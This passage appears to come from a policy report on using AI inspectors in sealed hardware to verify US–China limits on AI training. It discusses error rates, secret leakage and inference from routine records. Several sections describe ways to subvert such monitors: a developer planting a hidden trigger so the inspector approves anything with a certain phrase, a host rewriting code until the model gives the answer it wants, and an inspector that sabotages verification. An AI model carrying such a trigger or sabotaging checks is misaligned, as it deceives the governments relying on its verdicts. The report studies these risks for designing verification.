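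Much of the work of checking a compute limit is arithmetic, which an ordinary program does better than a language model. Shumailov and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 1,000 small networks of coloured points and asked whether any connected points had the same colour. It was right 35 per cent of the time and recognised only 14 per cent of the correct colourings. Newer models would do better, but even models of that time wrote a correct program for the check more often than they carried out the check correctly themselves. An AI inspector is more useful for questions that need judgement, such as whether software described as serving customers also changes the weights, or whether training text contains forbidden material on pathogens.

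### Whose model it is

Neither China nor the United States would trust an AI inspector trained in the other country. The developer could have given the model a hidden trigger that tests would miss, like the one in Anthropic's experiment with insecure code. An inspector with such a trigger might approve anything that contained a certain phrase. A model could also be biased by accident. For example, if it was trained on much more American code than Chinese code, it might flag unfamiliar coding habits as suspicious.

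With an open-weight model, both governments could at least examine the same file. Shumailov and colleagues think that sealed hardware practically requires an open-weight model, because the parties must be able to check what is running. But they also point out that a host with its own copy can rewrite the comments and file names in its code thousands of times until the model gives the answer the host wants, and only then invite the inspectors.

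The secretariat could make cheating harder by drawing the model at random from a list on the day of the inspection, so that a cheat would need records that could fool every model on the list. It could also run one American and one Chinese model and investigate if either flagged a possible violation. If each model missed 10 per cent of violations independently, both would miss 1 per cent. The real figure would be higher, since models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes.

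Another reply, which Vaynman suggests in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, is for experts from both governments to build the AI tool together from the beginning, because neither government will believe the other's claims about a finished one. American and Soviet specialists cooperated on technical projects even when relations were tense. Training a small inspector with 8 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments of text would take the example cluster only about 33 hours. Both governments could repeat random steps of that training to confirm that nobody had interfered. However, neither could read all the training text, so someone could hide a trigger in it.

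### Tests of sealed models

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) describe what they call the first working version of Shumailov's idea. They ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on an NVIDIA H100 chip in its sealed mode and had them answer questions about texts that contained secrets. When an attacker asked questions designed to extract those secrets, the unprotected models revealed them in 49 to 100 per cent of answers, depending on the model and the task. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such attacks and added another model to screen and rewrite their answers, which reduced average leakage to 5 per cent or less.

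The study calls this leak rate negligible, but a government would not, because an inspector who could ask 100 questions might get several secrets. The true rate is probably higher, because the study counted only secrets that its software had recognised in advance and excluded attacks on the hardware through timing, power use and similar signals. The result is a good argument for fixed answers, since a model that can only say "yes" or "no" cannot include a line of code in its answer.

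Even a one-word answer can be revealing if the host can watch how the model reaches it. Duddu and He found that an observer who saw which records a model opened could guess a relevant one 63 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when the model read every record in the same order. In an inspection, reading every record in the same order would stop the company from learning which files had aroused suspicion, but it becomes prohibitively slow above about 100,000 records.

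The sealed hardware also signed a statement linking the model, the texts and the answer, which added less than 0.2 per cent to the running time. Such a statement proves which model gave the answer but not that the answer was right, and it is worth nothing to a government that distrusts Intel and NVIDIA. Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting a secret among machines from several providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. If each has a probability *p* of being caught and the penalty is *C*, the secret is safe as long as it is worth no more than

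*kC* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ] ÷ (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With three providers, a 50% chance of catching each one and a penalty of $100 million, the limit is $2.1 billion. This calculation does not suit a contest between states, because a company that steals on its government's orders need not fear the penalty. Using one American and one Chinese provider would help more, as neither would assist the other. But the model has to read the secret in one piece, unless the providers' machines compute jointly without revealing their parts to each other. One such method, cited by Duddu and He, takes about five minutes to produce one fragment of text with a model of 7 billion weights.

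AI agents are also bad at judging whether their surroundings are secure. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models play the inventor's agent in Stephenson's scheme and scored how much each disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The average score was 0.30 when the instructions described the environment as unprotected and 0.45 when they described it as sealed. A passed security check raised the average only to 0.47, and three of the ten models disclosed less. A failed check cut it to 0.09, and every model disclosed less.

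None of these models was running in a sealed environment. They had only text to go on, and a sentence claiming protection was enough to change what they revealed. An AI inspector would depend just as much on what it was shown, so it could not tell a company's real records from a false set. The fingerprints and repeated computations would still be needed to establish that the records were real.

### How far to trust the verdict

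*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that AI screen all code at organisations likely to carry out banned research and report only findings relevant to compliance. It warns that the host might not run the right review every time, and that the AI might lack the skill, be manipulated or sabotage the verification. It gives no error rates, and there appears to be no published test of how reliably an AI can judge a large developer's code against a treaty rule. In Duddu and He's experiments, the protected models scored only 0.62 to 0.80 out of 1 for matching the correct answers to reading questions, even though the texts were short passages, mostly from encyclopaedia articles.

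If violations are rare, even a small error rate would make most alarms false. An AI inspector that examined 200 data centres every month would give 2,400 verdicts a year, and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce 24 false alarms. If there was also one real violation that year, and the inspector had an 80 per cent chance of noticing it, only about 3 per cent of all alarms would be genuine. Treating each alarm as an accusation would therefore wreck the agreement. It would be sensible to respond by repeating some of the company's computations, since the secretariat would have about 25 cases a year to follow up instead of 2,400.

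The follow-up must not reveal what the sealed room protected. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) points out that checking an AI's output can itself expose sensitive data when it requires an outside judgement or measurement. If experts had to read the code to decide whether a "yes" was correct, the company would have to reveal its code after all. Instead, the model could mark the suspicious part of the records inside the room, and the computer there could repeat the calculation recorded in that part and release only the result.

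American and Chinese engineers could measure a model's error rate beforehand by planting violations in published training code. If the model found all 59 violations in a random sample of one kind, they could be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than one in 20 of that kind. The result would not apply to other kinds of violation, and anyone trying to cheat would look for one of those.

The alternative may be no verification at all. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a treaty to halt AI development would be "toothless" without verification, because each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on with its own. An inspector that caught four out of five violations would give a government much better grounds for restraint than a promise would, as long as the other side had not found a reliable way to fool it.

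### Harmless records that reveal a schedule

Intelligence agencies have long collected more than their analysts can examine. By 2021, when Vaynman wrote, American agencies were investing in AI to work through satellite images. She warned that such tools would also affect inspections. A host used to have a fair idea of what it needed to hide, but it cannot now tell which details will matter to an adversary whose software combines many sources.

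In War on the Rocks, Daley applies the point to AI agreements. A series of attestations (signed statements of compliance) may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and reports of chip outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images and data on power use, hiring, publications and chip deliveries, these records could show when a new model is coming or how much computing a state could mobilise in a crisis.

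Suppose the example company starts its declared run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations on 1 March. The secretariat holds the site and dates only as a fingerprint, so the company thinks its schedule is safe. A rival has these records:

| Record | Source | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The company's run last year took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations | Registry | The size of an earlier run |
| One site used a steady 12 megawatts for 35 days last year, and has done so again since 1 March | Power grid and satellites | How long that run took, and when the new one began |
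| The new run will take 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Registry | It is 2.5 times as large, so it should last 87.5 days and end on 27 May |
| 2,000 chips were out of service from 20 to 25 March | Outage report to the secretariat | Training probably stopped for five days, so it should end on 1 June |
| The company wants 40 temporary testers from 8 June, and its last model went on sale six weeks after training | Job adverts and news reports | The new model should go on sale in mid-July |

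The steady power use suggests a training run, because a service for customers would normally use less at night. By the end of March, the rival knows roughly when the weights will be finished and when the model will go on sale. It could time its own release accordingly, or plan to break into the company's network in early June.

The rival could have obtained the power readings and job adverts without an agreement, but it needed the declared total to work out the finishing date from the starting date. If the company had declared only that the run would take between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, the rival would have had to allow for anything from 29 to 292 days. The company could submit only a fingerprint of the exact figure until the run was over. This would protect the schedule only until power use dropped, when the rival could estimate the total from the length of the run. Outage reports could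 also wait until the end of the quarter, although the secretariat would then be slower to notice missing chips.

Daley adds that a state must consider what a rival's future systems may learn from data the rival stores today. For example, the rival might have years of power readings from sites where it cannot tell training from other work. If a former employee later publishes the dates of a single run, the rival can use them to calibrate its software and reanalyze the whole archive. Old release dates would be worthless by then, but information about how fast each site recovers from a breakdown, or which sites work for the army, could remain useful for years. The parties could promise to delete old records, but neither could confirm that the other had kept no copy.

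### Which effect is stronger

Vaynman judges a monitoring technology by how it affects three things: what a state can observe without the other's consent, whether that state can show the other side exactly what it has collected, and how easily a cheat can hide. Small satellites do well because they mainly improve observation from outside. She expects AI to make agreements less likely overall. It would help states verify limits that need no inspections, but a host would not know what an AI-equipped inspector could deduce. AI would also help cheats produce false reports and satellite images, or disguise equipment so that a detection program misclassified it.

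Her assessment of AI inspectors depends partly on how secret each state's algorithms are. An open-weight model removes some of that secrecy, and a fixed answer limits what the inspecting state can learn, however capable the model is. Under those conditions, a better model improves verification without exposing more, provided the seal holds and neither side has tampered with the model. AI favours espionage more when an agreement gives each government detailed records to keep, because every advance in analysis makes those records more revealing, even if the agreement stays the same.

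How much the rival can already see also matters. Declaring a large commercial data centre adds little to what satellites and job adverts show, whereas a few routine reports from a closed military site may be the rival's best information about it. Neither Vaynman nor Daley measures these effects, so governments would have to judge the balance site by site and revise their judgements as analysis improves. Daley expects them to run into problems. A government that releases less to protect itself leaves more doubt about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement in the other country can use that doubt to demand more access.

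Vaynman suspects that states will often keep using cameras and human inspectors, because both sides know what these can reveal. By the same reasoning, the United States and China may prefer a short chip-hour counting program that their engineers can read line by line to a more capable AI inspector that neither side fully understands. That program would be enough to check the runs declared under the reference agreement, but not to check a rule about training methods or data, because a person or an AI would have to interpret the code.
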